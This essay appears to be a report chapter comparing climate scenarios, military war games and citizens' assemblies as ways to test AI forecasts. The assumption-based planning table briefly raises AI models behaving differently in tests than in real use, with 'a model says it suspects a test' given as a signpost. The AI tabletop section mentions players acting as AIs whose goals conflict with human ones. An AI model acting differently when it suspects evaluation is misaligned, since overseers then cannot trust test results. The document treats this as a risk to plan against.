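### The dispute over probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say how likely any of them was. Schneider (2001) objected in a *Nature* article, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, that the world must first assess how likely warming is. Two of the scenarios' developers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Nature* two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

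The IPCC (2007) later set out the reasoning on both sides. Schneider's side thought if experts didn't supply probabilities, decision-makers would make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias. The other side thought experts' probabilities couldn't represent the real uncertainty, because too much about how the world works was unknown or disputed.

Schneider's side was right that users would assume probabilities. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 review for the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that the developers called their six main scenarios "equally sound" but denied that this meant "equally likely". Many users still assigned probabilities, some by counting scenarios and others by treating every value in the range as equally likely.

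These shortcuts can give quite different answers. One low scenario had emissions of 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100, and one high scenario had 30 billion. If every value in between is equally likely, the chance of more than 20 billion is about 40%. If two of the six scenarios were above 20 billion, counting scenarios would give 33%. Adding another high scenario would raise that to 43%, even with no new evidence about emissions.

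Users also tend to pick the middle scenario and treat it as a forecast, so many developers prefer to provide an even number of scenarios. The newest set has seven, and its developers have had to warn readers that the one called "Medium" is not the "most likely" one.

But there are also strong arguments against assigning probabilities to scenarios. *Global-Change Scenarios* explains that some critics think a complex scenario has no clear boundaries. "High growth and more globalisation" describes a vague group of futures, so it is hard to say what a 20% chance of it would mean. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) adds that decision-makers find experts' probabilities most credible when those probabilities fit their own values and priorities.

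Lempert and colleagues prefer to bring in probabilities at the end of the analysis, much as in robust decision making. For example, an analyst might show that one policy is the better choice for anyone who thinks a doubling of CO₂ will probably cause more than 3.5°C of warming. Readers can then see what they would have to believe to support the policy.

*Global-Change Scenarios* suggests a sensible compromise in which scenarios about a single quantity get probabilities, while complex ones may only support a phrase like "less likely". By that standard, a forecast of when AI will automate coding should come with probabilities, but the story of spies and committee votes around it may allow only rough wording.

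### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The best-known misreading of a climate scenario concerns RCP8.5, whose history McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) trace in *Factcheck* from its publication in 2011. RCP8.5 was the highest of four standard pathways for climate modellers. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario assumed no climate policy, and its developers meant it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of no-policy scenarios in the literature.

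The 90th percentile of published climate scenarios does not imply a 10% chance of something worse. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that nobody had designed the scenarios to be equally likely. The percentile partly reflects which futures modellers found worth studying.

RCP8.5 had some basis in 2011. Global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries. However, the scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which two scientists called "exceptionally unlikely" in 2017.

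By then, some researchers were describing RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Modellers use a no-policy baseline to measure what climate policies achieve, but most people would take "business as usual" to mean what will happen if things carry on as they are. RCP8.5 assumed that emissions would keep rising, but *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of South Korean policy, calls it "business as usual" and describes it as what happens if current emissions continue.

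The label can distort a policy's estimated benefits. In an invented example, a country would suffer $100 billion of damage under RCP8.5 and $40 billion with a climate policy, so the policy seems to prevent $60 billion of damage. If a realistic future without the policy would cause only $60 billion of damage, the policy prevents $20 billion. It may still be a good policy, but an opponent who noticed the error could use it to discredit the whole analysis.

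Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, replied on RealClimate (2020) that dropping the phrase "business as usual" was fine but "not very substantive". Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a recent newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Mann's worry about how people use the argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether coal use will grow fivefold.

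Schwalm and colleagues made the most direct defence of RCP8.5. According to a summary by TABLE, they found that it was the closest of the four pathways to total emissions since 2005, and a good match for the emissions expected under current and stated policies up to 2050. But McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, a much lower pathway.

The two findings can be reconciled. A running total includes the early years, when emissions roughly followed RCP8.5, while yearly figures show that growth has since flattened. A match up to 2050 is also weak evidence about the second half of the century, which matters because RCP8.5 assumes a coal boom that lasts until 2100.

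### Retiring the scenario

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cited cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. CO₂ emissions in their High scenario are about half those in SSP5-8.5. They also raised the low end of the emissions range because the world did not start cutting emissions quickly in 2020. Even in the Very Low scenario, warming now exceeds 1.5°C before temperatures fall again.

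Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between warming under SSP5-8.5 and warming under current policies. He attributes the other 1°C to a baseline that was never particularly likely. Hausfather is a leading critic of RCP8.5, but Van Vuuren, who helped develop both the old and new scenarios, also told McSweeney and colleagues that it had never been a likely outcome.

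In May, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had neither developed the scenario behind those projections nor retired it. More importantly, a scenario that explores a bad future isn't wrong just because the world avoids it. But scientists who called this one "business as usual" had made it easy to mistake for a failed forecast.

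Some critics think the new set repeats the problem. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, published by the conservative American think tank AEI, objects that the developers chose the "highest plausible" scenario without formally assessing plausibility. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is subjective. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", and expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. So they have made rough judgements of probability but declined to give numbers, because the methods for producing numbers depend on choices that many of their colleagues don't share.

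A stated probability might have prevented some of the confusion, since it is hard to call a scenario "business as usual" if its developers give it a 5% chance. But after a decade of rapid growth in coal, experts in 2011 might have given it a much higher chance, which would have made the mistake look more authoritative.

### The carbon removal inside the models

A reader who knew about coal could at least see what was odd about RCP8.5. Many low-warming scenarios had a less visible weakness, because they relied on removing huge amounts of CO₂ from the air later in the century, for example by burning crops for energy and burying the CO₂. Critics complained that large-scale carbon removal had entered climate policy through model assumptions that few readers saw.

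Many integrated assessment models calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature goal, and they give future costs less weight than present ones. Suppose it costs $50 to avoid emitting a tonne of CO₂ now and $200 to remove a tonne in 55 years. If the model discounts future costs by 5% a year, the $200 counts as about $14 today, so it is cheaper to emit now and remove the CO₂ later. At 2% a year it counts as about $67, so it is cheaper to cut emissions now. The choice between 2% and 5% is partly a judgement about what people owe their grandchildren, but a reader who sees only "limits warming to 1.5°C" can't tell that this judgement was made.

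The new scenarios still depend on carbon removal. By Hausfather's count, the Very Low scenario removes 655 billion tonnes of CO₂ by 2150. The "Low-to-Negative" scenario removes 2,360 billion tonnes, about 60 years of today's emissions. It would store about 1,750 billion tonnes underground, more than the prudent limit of 1,460 billion tonnes in one recent study, though within that study's range of uncertainty. Modellers are now checking such assumptions more explicitly. For a newer collection of scenarios, Riahi and colleagues list screening criteria that include a limit on underground storage and a check on bioenergy use.

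Hopeful AI scenarios can also rely on a technology to avert disaster, such as the safer AI design in the better ending of *AI 2027*. Readers of any scenario that ends well should identify the technology that makes the ending possible and ask whether anyone has built it.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Climate and environmental planners have used scenarios so widely that researchers have had many chances to study the results. But the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), which reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenarios, found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits people often claim. This finding carries extra weight because one of the review's researchers, Robert Lempert, has spent much of his career developing scenario methods.

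Only one of the 52 studies measured whether organisations that used scenarios performed better. It found that scenario use was associated with higher profits in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. This is weak evidence, since profitable companies may have more money to spend on planners.

The review also found that managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat they can do nothing about. Stories in which superintelligent AIs kill almost everyone may be rejected for the same reason, unless they also show what someone could have done earlier. A comparison of 22 scenario exercises found that none of those based on formal models included a surprise, and that nearly all the exercises with surprises relied on people's intuition. People will probably have to add surprises to a story themselves, even if they use a model to keep it consistent.

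Later research on workshops is more encouraging about learning, but it has similar gaps. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (Oriol, Jorns and colleagues, 2024) combined four systematic reviews covering 112 case studies, some of which may overlap. Local people helped develop the scenarios in most cases. The reviews often reported that participants came to understand each other and their shared problems better.

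They could say much less about what happened next. In the review of 42 projects in mountain regions, none did both monitoring and evaluation. In another review, of 23 projects, fewer than half did any monitoring, and most of those stopped monitoring when the project ended. The evaluations found some short-term effects but could not show whether they lasted. Oriol and colleagues suggest that organisers set aside money for follow-up from the start, which seems good advice for citizens' assemblies on AI too.

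Participants can also leave out futures they would rather not think about. In one African project, which followed a revolution and a long, unstable transition, the group was reluctant to write unpleasant scenarios. Organisers who let the public write AI scenarios may therefore need to ask for an unpleasant one.

Making scenarios compulsory does not guarantee that anyone will use them. Wade and colleagues studied 24 large Australian companies and found that many treated their climate scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise, according to a summary by Chermack and colleagues. Most companies gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or how the results had affected strategy. Only some showed a real change in their investments, business model or risk management. The researchers relied on public reports, so some companies may have planned more seriously than they showed. But investors could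 not check this, because the companies chose their own methods and their results were hard to compare.

Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers also write their own risk scenarios. If regulators want these to be more than a formality, they could ask each developer to name one decision that a scenario changed. They could also give all developers the same few scenarios to start from, since climate modellers already work from a shared set.

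### What carries over to AI

The confusion over "business as usual" could easily happen again with AI. Saeri and colleagues used that phrase for the condition behind their 21.5% estimate, and the British government's AI scenarios assume that it does not intervene. Both choices help measure what a policy would achieve, but a newspaper could present either as a forecast. The new climate scenarios avoid this by replacing no-policy baselines with current policies, which governments then keep, strengthen or weaken. AI scenarios could also start from current policies.

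The retirement of RCP8.5 also shows that critics can change an official set of scenarios. They succeeded partly because the scenario had a published assumption about coal and anyone could look up how much coal the world was burning. AI scenarios could include similar figures, such as chip production or the share of company code that AI writes. The change still came nine years after the 2017 paper on coal, and most of the critics were specialists.

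Climate modellers all start from the same physical laws, and AI forecasters have no equivalent. Lempert and colleagues describe how researchers used temperature records going back to 1856 to estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. These laws and records let Hausfather give a range of warming for each emissions path. An AI forecaster who assumes a certain growth in computing power has no comparable way to estimate how many people will be harmed. AI records are also short. The original timelines model for *AI 2027*, for example, was based on 11 data points.

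Climate researchers don't have such laws for society either. Lempert and colleagues consider probabilities much less convincing for the social and economic forces behind emissions, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th in important ways. Most of an AI risk estimate resembles the social and economic part of a climate scenario, so the ranges in an AI scenario are less trustworthy than the ranges for warming, even if they look the same on a chart.

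AI also changes too fast for the same procedure. The new climate scenarios took 34 months to design, from the first meeting in June 2023 to publication of the design in April 2026, with public reviews and an advisory group of about 80 people. If the time horizon of AI systems doubled every four months, it would grow about 360-fold in that time. An AI version of the process would still need public review, but would have to finish it in weeks and repeat it whenever the forecasts changed.

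## What defence planning and war games show

Defence planners have written scenarios for longer than climate researchers have. They also play them out in war games, where an opponent tries to make the plan fail. A war game takes hours or weeks instead of years, so it could keep up with changes in AI better than the climate process. But the opponent can only challenge a plan if the organisers accept the result.

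### Why RAND analysts began writing stories

In the early 1950s, analysts at the US Air Force-funded RAND Corporation used computers to compare thousands of possible weapon systems and pick the best. Herman Kahn, a physicist who joined in 1947, was an expert in Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that SaferAI now uses to estimate cybercrime risk. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes how Kahn came to distrust such calculations.

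Kahn and a colleague, Irwin Mann, separated two kinds of uncertainty. Analysts can calculate "statistical uncertainty", such as how often a missile will miss. "Real uncertainty" comes from differences in people's assumptions and aims, such as how they weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. Kahn complained that to make a problem calculable, analysts often had to simplify it so much that the answer was less useful than a sensible guess about the original problem. Some of his colleagues boasted of the millions of multiplications behind a result and asked whether anyone wanted to argue with an electronic machine, and Kahn said he did.

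Kahn used written scenarios to ask how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each side could do at each step to prevent it or change its course. For example, a calculation might show how many bombers would survive a surprise attack. Someone writing a scenario also has to explain why anyone would attack that week, and who could have stopped it. Kahn thought this work forced analysts to face details they could avoid in an abstract argument.

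After leaving RAND in 1961 to help found the Hudson Institute, Herman Kahn wanted analysts to write down the assumptions behind their scenarios so that others could inspect them. This made the scenarios easier to dispute but gave nobody a reason to believe them, and Kahn said openly that he made his up. His best-known set, published in 1967, looked ahead to 2000. It had a prosperous "Standard World" and several less comfortable variations, but scholars have mostly discussed the Standard World. Kahn had warned that 33 years without political or technological surprises would be very surprising.

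### How a war game works

In a war game, people make decisions in an imagined conflict and then deal with the consequences. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Pentagon runs them. A sponsor, such as a navy logistics office, has a question and pays for the game. Designers write an opening scenario and assign roles, usually with a blue team for their own side and a red team for the enemy. The teams choose their moves, someone decides what happens as a result (adjudication), and the teams move again. Afterwards, the organisers discuss the game with the players and write a report for the sponsor.

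Adjudication, which decides the outcome of each move, is the part of a war game that matters most to anyone who wants to challenge the result. Some games use a fixed table. If the table gives an attack a 60% chance of success, the umpire can roll a ten-sided die and count one to six as a success. A player who disagrees can dispute the 60% figure. In other games, experts decide each outcome. This lets them deal with unexpected moves, but players can dispute a decision only if the experts explain it. In both kinds of game, a control group usually runs the game and can overrule a result.

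In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians built a Cold War game with fixed rules to keep the players' judgement out of it. In this game, a hydrogen bomb attack usually destroyed between 30% and 60% of a country's capital. RAND's social scientists thought the mathematicians had only hidden their own judgement in the numbers, and built a rival game that relied on players' knowledge of politics and history.

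According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the two games, players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one round, the two superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied both countries. Players in the social scientists' game never used nuclear weapons. One of the social scientists recalled a crushing sense of responsibility and said that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious when they had to choose.

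The history credits this restraint to the second game's realism, which made players take their choices seriously. That is plausible, but the two games also had different rules and different kinds of players, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Still, two games about the same conflict, at the same institution, can give opposite results, so a report that "the players started a nuclear war" is hard to interpret without knowing the rules.

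### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented case of organisers overruling a challenge is Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that the US military held in July and August 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an exercise with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations that combined real and simulated troops. It tested "rapid decisive operations", a plan for defeating an enemy quickly by using better information and closely coordinated strikes.

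Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force. He set out his complaints within weeks in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released part of the document in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

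Blue had sent Red an ultimatum and moved its ships into the Gulf, so Van Riper struck first. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that the losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, and that none were major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue. Staff then found a fault in the simulation that had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles fired from aircraft. The naval officer recounted without any hits from those missiles, which reduced the losses by only one ship.

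From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and attack them, because real troops were about to land and the simulated war had to match the landing. A week later, Blue could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, so the control group told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue also failed to find the red commander, so the organisers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

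One intervention directly affected the evidence for the plan. Blue's commander praised an early raid as proof of the value of a new intelligence database, one of the things the exercise was testing. Van Riper reported that the information had come from the control group, and that staff later "reversed-engineered" the raid to tie it to the database.

This account comes from a commander whose decisions were overruled, but there are reasons to trust much of it. He rated the effect of each restriction separately and called several minor. He also accepted that the simulation might have left Red with too many troops on the islands. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* adds that the command acknowledged in its own review that Red's freedom was limited so that Blue would win.

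The organisers had some good reasons to intervene. After the simulated fleet sank, they could not send thousands of troops home, and restarting the game let them test other things. But they were wrong to keep treating the exercise as a fair test. The final report called it "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", even though Blue's enemy was not allowed to win during the last part of the exercise.

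Yanoschik, who worked for a US Army experimentation branch, later recommended that staff overrule a simulation only under procedures they have explained beforehand, because participants otherwise lose confidence in it. An AI exercise could follow the same rule. If the red team steals the leading model in the first hour, the organisers may want to undo the theft so that everyone else can keep playing. They should then report that the theft succeeded, and not cite the rest of the game as evidence that the security plan works.

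### Planning for assumptions to fail

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the enemy the Army had planned for was disappearing. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps.

1. List the assumptions the plan depends on, including those nobody has written down.
2. Find the ones that could plausibly fail during the life of the plan, and whose failure would force the planners to change it.
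3. Choose signposts, which are events that would warn that an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a government plans to have a public institute test every leading AI model before release (the details are invented). The institute can test one model at a time, and each test takes six weeks, so it can test eight models a year.

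| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies release no more than eight models a year | A seventh release before September | Agree on a release calendar | Train a second testing team |
| Models behave in tests as they do in use | A model says it suspects a test | Make the tests more realistic | Monitor models after release |
| The dangerous models come from companies that cooperate | A foreign model matches the best domestic one | Negotiate access with other governments | Strengthen hospitals and power grids |

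To fill in this table, planners only need to agree that an assumption could fail, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely that is. A lay reader can check the first row by counting companies. If five companies each release two models a year, the plan has already failed.

The method has weaknesses too. Planners can't list an assumption they haven't noticed. As with exploratory scenarios, a government still has to judge which failures deserve its money. Someone also has to act when a signpost appears. In Millennium Challenge, the plan depended on enough of the fleet surviving to land troops, but when that assumption failed, the organisers restored the ships.

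### What is known about whether war games work

The Pentagon credits war games with helping the US Navy prepare for the Pacific campaign in the Second World War, but it has little systematic evidence about its recent games. About five years after Pentagon leaders began promoting war games, a practitioner observed in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that nobody knew whether the department's games were working.

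The GAO reviewed how the Pentagon runs its war games but did not assess whether they improve decisions. Officials told the auditors that war games are not predictive and that no single game should justify a major decision. They also said games are vulnerable to bias, including from designs that predetermine the outcome. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to promote systems it was selling. Sponsors' staff may also avoid embarrassing results.

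Records were scattered across separate systems, and some organisations did not record or share results. Some officials responsible for war games had never heard of the Pentagon's central repository. These gaps make it hard to compare many games about the same enemy, one of the few ways to find out whether their results agree. The GAO made ten recommendations, including better sharing of data, and the Pentagon accepted them.

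Repeating a game is difficult as well as expensive. Robert Specht, a RAND mathematician, saw in the 1950s that realistic games are too complicated to repeat exactly, and that simplifying them enough to repeat leaves out much of the world. Even several repetitions give only a rough answer. If seven of ten identical games end in war, the underlying chance of war could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A thousand more repetitions would not show how likely a real war is, because they would measure only the chance of war under the game's rules.

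### AI tabletop exercises

AI researchers have adapted war games into tabletop exercises, in which players talk through a crisis without moving real forces. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and leading AI companies over several imagined years, and facilitators decide the results of their moves. In the exercise that the AI Futures Project used while writing *AI 2027*, someone also plays the AIs, whose goals may conflict with everyone else's.

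In 2024, the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* published the patterns they noticed over four years and 43 games. Races between the teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Weak cybersecurity could change the course of a game. The facilitators know the game well, but they designed or ran it, and their impressions are weaker evidence than a comparison of games with different rules would be.

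Both exercises assume that AI will become transformative and that companies and countries will compete over it. Players can slow the race or lose it, but they are unlikely to discover that AI progress has stalled. If the race ends badly in most games, that gives some evidence about how people behave in a race but almost none about whether one will happen. Organisers could test how much the rules matter by randomly assigning some groups to a version in which progress is slower or stolen models are less useful.

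The exercises may still help forecasters. Someone playing China's leader may think of a response that a scenario's writers missed, and the writers can then decide whether it is realistic. But most players have been AI researchers, officials or policy specialists, and many had already read the same forecasts. If they all expect a race, they may start one in the game because they think that is how it is supposed to go.

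### What would change with lay players

Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, argued that a useful study game needs teams whose members together know the issues involved. This is a serious objection to putting randomly chosen people in charge of a nuclear arsenal or an AI laboratory in a game, but a much weaker objection to letting them play people like themselves, whose behaviour experts often have to imagine.

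Nobody properly played the public in Millennium Challenge. Van Riper complained that the simulated news was heavily biased towards Blue, so Blue's players never had to consider how the American or world public might react. When two people playing journalists asked hostile questions, Blue barred them from its press conferences. In an AI game, a group of nurses could decide whether hospital staff would keep using a system after a fatal error, and call-centre workers could decide whether to strike, so that the facilitators wouldn't have to guess.

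Lay players might also take the game more seriously than specialists who have played it before, or they might defer to the facilitator on anything technical. Organisers could reduce that deference by giving players a formal right to question rulings and requiring the facilitator to give reasons. The published report would list every disputed ruling and every result the organisers overruled. A player who thought a company could not replace its call centre in three months could then get the outcome changed, or at least get an explanation.

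Cost is an obstacle to running war games. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* puts the cost of a typical US government game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A tabletop exercise needs only a room, a few facilitators and an afternoon, so organisers could afford to run the same AI game twice, with one group of officials and one of residents. If the residents shut the system down in the second round and the officials never did, the organisers would have found an assumption about the public they should examine.

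## What citizens' assemblies on AI have been able to challenge

Residents chosen by lot in Britain, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States have met to discuss AI. They have disputed a legal classification, an error limit and the organisers' agenda. But organisers and journalists don't describe any meeting where members were given an AI forecast with its assumptions and asked what was wrong with it. The meetings are therefore useful evidence of how lay people handle broad questions about AI, but much weaker evidence of whether they could dispute a technical estimate.

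### How an assembly runs

The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually start by mailing invitations to a large number of people. They draw members from those who volunteer, so that the group roughly matches the population in age, sex and education. The members hear introductory talks, question experts, discuss the subject in small groups, write recommendations and vote on them.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a typical case. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva and wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey about AI, and 177 volunteered to attend for four days. About 49% of the volunteers had a degree, so the organisers used a weighted draw, which gave people from over-represented groups a lower chance of selection. In the final group of 40, 37.5% had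 a degree. About 17% of the graduates who volunteered got a place, compared with 28% of the other volunteers.

A weighted draw can't correct for people's willingness to take part. Only 2.5% of those who received a letter volunteered, and people willing to spend two weekends talking about AI probably differ from the rest. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about it.

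On the first day, the Swiss members heard an introduction to AI and questioned two national politicians. On the second day, they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. They cut these to five on the third day and spent the fourth writing proposals, which they edited as a group on a large screen. They voted when they had to choose between proposals.

| Panel | Members | Time | Task | Result |
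|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel, 2023 | 12 | One week | Give a verdict on AI after following events around a summit | Recommendations, starting with a global governing body |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | Say how AI should develop in Europe | Nine key messages |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Four days | Choose the main issues and propose responses | 20 proposals |
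| Snohomish County, Washington State, 2026 | 40 selected, 29 finished | Three weekends | Advise the county on using AI | 35 recommendations |

The British panel was the smallest, but its members were closest to the debate about advanced AI. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023), they attended and discussed the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit, and followed news from the summit itself. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. People can support such a body whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, so the recommendation doesn't show what the panel thought of any forecast they heard.

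### Who briefed the members

The organisers, not the members, arranged the speakers at the three larger assemblies. In Switzerland, the main expert was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised and part-funded the assembly. His introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and Swiss projects. The members proposed, among other things, lasting public funding for AI research, and named EPFL as an example of who should get it.

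This doesn't show that the briefing was biased. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and in the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. But members who like a speaker may not notice what the speaker left out, so their ratings are weak evidence that the briefing was balanced.

In Belgium, the members had more control over the subject. *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, describes how members tried out 15 uses of AI, chose their own themes and questioned guest speakers. On the last weekend, experts commented on the members' draft. The speakers and experts came from universities, hospitals, government and companies including Microsoft, which also had a seat on the oversight committee. None of the organisations the report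 lists works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI.

Snohomish County's assembly heard from academics, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from county staff, so members could not ask the people who ran the county's systems how those systems worked. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that several members wanted to question the people whose work they were writing rules for. A councillor had recommended sending the county's IT staff, but the county executive's office kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. That worry is reasonable, but staff could have answered questions without helping to write the recommendations.

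### A jobs forecast that went unchallenged

The Belgian panel made the clearest use of a forecast. Its report says the International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will change the jobs of around 60% of workers and eliminate 7% of jobs. The members noted that specialists did not yet have an accurate forecast, but they used the 7% figure again when asking how Europe could absorb the job losses. They suggested exploring a tax on profits from AI and a universal basic income.

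The report gives no date, range or method for the 7%. People don't need to know economics to ask for the date, and the answer could change the policy. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year. Losing 7% of jobs over 20 years means 0.35% a year, which employers could manage mostly by not replacing people who retire. Losing 7% in two years means 3.5% a year, which would require many redundancies.

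The members also, in effect, wrote an event chain. They feared that employers would need fewer people, that unemployment would rise, and that less money would then go into social security. An economist could have helped them put a number on each step and see which mattered most, but the report doesn't describe any such exercise.

They also repeated a claim that 14 billion views of one online video used as much energy as all the households in Ghent use in a year. If Ghent has about 120,000 households and each uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year (both rough figures), each view would use 30 watt-hours, or about two full phone charges, which seems high. Anyone with a calculator could have raised this objection, though the claim might still be right, since data centres and networks use energy as well.

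Some members may have raised such doubts, but the report might not show it because it gives the panel's conclusions and not a transcript. The organisers had also deliberately excluded descriptions of how AI and its components work, because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological" and wanted the panel to avoid technical details that would soon be out of date. This makes sense for a statement of values, but people can ask when jobs will be lost without knowing how a language model works.

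### Deepfakes and the AI Act

The Belgian members rejected one official judgement. They were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes as low risk, and argued that deepfakes should count as high risk because they can influence citizens, destroy reputations and put fake nude images of real people into circulation. They also argued that a law against illegal deepfakes doesn't solve the problem by itself.

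The panel's members were disputing how much certain harms should count. Someone could accept every expert estimate of how many deepfakes people will make and still think the law regulates deepfakes too lightly. But the panel came too late to influence the Act's original classification, because Belgium had helped to conclude the negotiations shortly before.

### An error limit in Snohomish County

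The Snohomish assembly came closest to disputing a number. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found it was wrong more than 15% of the time. Others thought this was too lenient and wanted a limit nearer 5%.

The definition of an error may matter more than either figure. Suppose an AI tool listens to 1,000 emergency calls, 20 of them about heart attacks. If it misses all 20 and is right about the other 980, its error rate is 2%. It would meet both limits but be useless for detecting heart attacks.

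Some evidence suggests that members noticed this kind of problem. Al Hleileh, who runs the technology company Civic Marketplace and spoke to the assembly, recalls in *A New Way to Hear from the Public* that they asked whether AI could be wrong in specific cases, not just overall. They also asked who would be accountable if an algorithm influenced a decision about a permit, and whether the resident would ever know. Hleileh has reason to praise the members, since he was their guest speaker and his company supported the article, but the questions he describes are good.

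One recommendation with over 95% support would have the county audit its AI systems for accuracy and reliability, at intervals based on each system's risk. As quoted in the article, it sets no error limit. Another would require an employee to check any algorithmic decision that harmed a resident, and would give the resident a way to appeal. This would probably help someone refused a permit more than either percentage would, but it would come too late for someone whose heart attack was missed.

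### Changing the agenda

Jessica Rhodes, who works with children at an elementary school, wanted the Snohomish assembly to spend more time on the environmental effects of data centres. She told KNKX that the facilitators had been "very dismissive" and kept returning to the set subject. The director of Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, replies in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that members had to focus on the specific question they were answering for the council.

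Rhodes's complaint was fair, because the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* had promised discussions with experts about environmental considerations. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time. After some argument, the facilitators agreed to add these to the final report as an appendix.

This dispute is the clearest example of a successful challenge in these assemblies. It is evidence that lay people can resist a narrow brief, though doing so took extra work outside the sessions.

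### Acting out an emergency call

Snohomish's organisers also used scenarios, which members acted out on the second weekend. In one, someone calls the emergency services about a heart attack and gets an AI operator that doesn't recognise how serious it is. In another, a resident confronts an elected official about new data centres. The members then wrote recommendations based on what they had experienced.

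The facilitator wanted people to understand other points of view and see the value of their own. Acting out an emergency call probably does this well, because everyone can imagine making one, but it is a poor way to judge how likely the failure is. The scene showed a possible future. In Snohomish County today, people still answer emergency calls, and an AI tool called Cora helps them decide what to ask.

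A scenario like this may also influence advice about the real system, as it did for the transport planners who each studied one assigned future. Members strongly disliked the idea of talking to a machine, but many probably felt that way before the exercise. Organisers could have added a second scene in which Cora prompts a tired human operator to ask a question that saves the caller's life. Members could then have asked the county how often each kind of case occurs.

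### More favourable to AI, for unclear reasons

Organisers in Belgium gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. Members answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
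| AI will have a major impact on my working life | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The fall in concern about employment is surprising, because the same people had just written about rising unemployment and the loss of 7% of jobs. They may have come to think that new jobs would replace the old ones or that governments could manage the change. The speakers may also have reassured them more than the evidence justified. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end.

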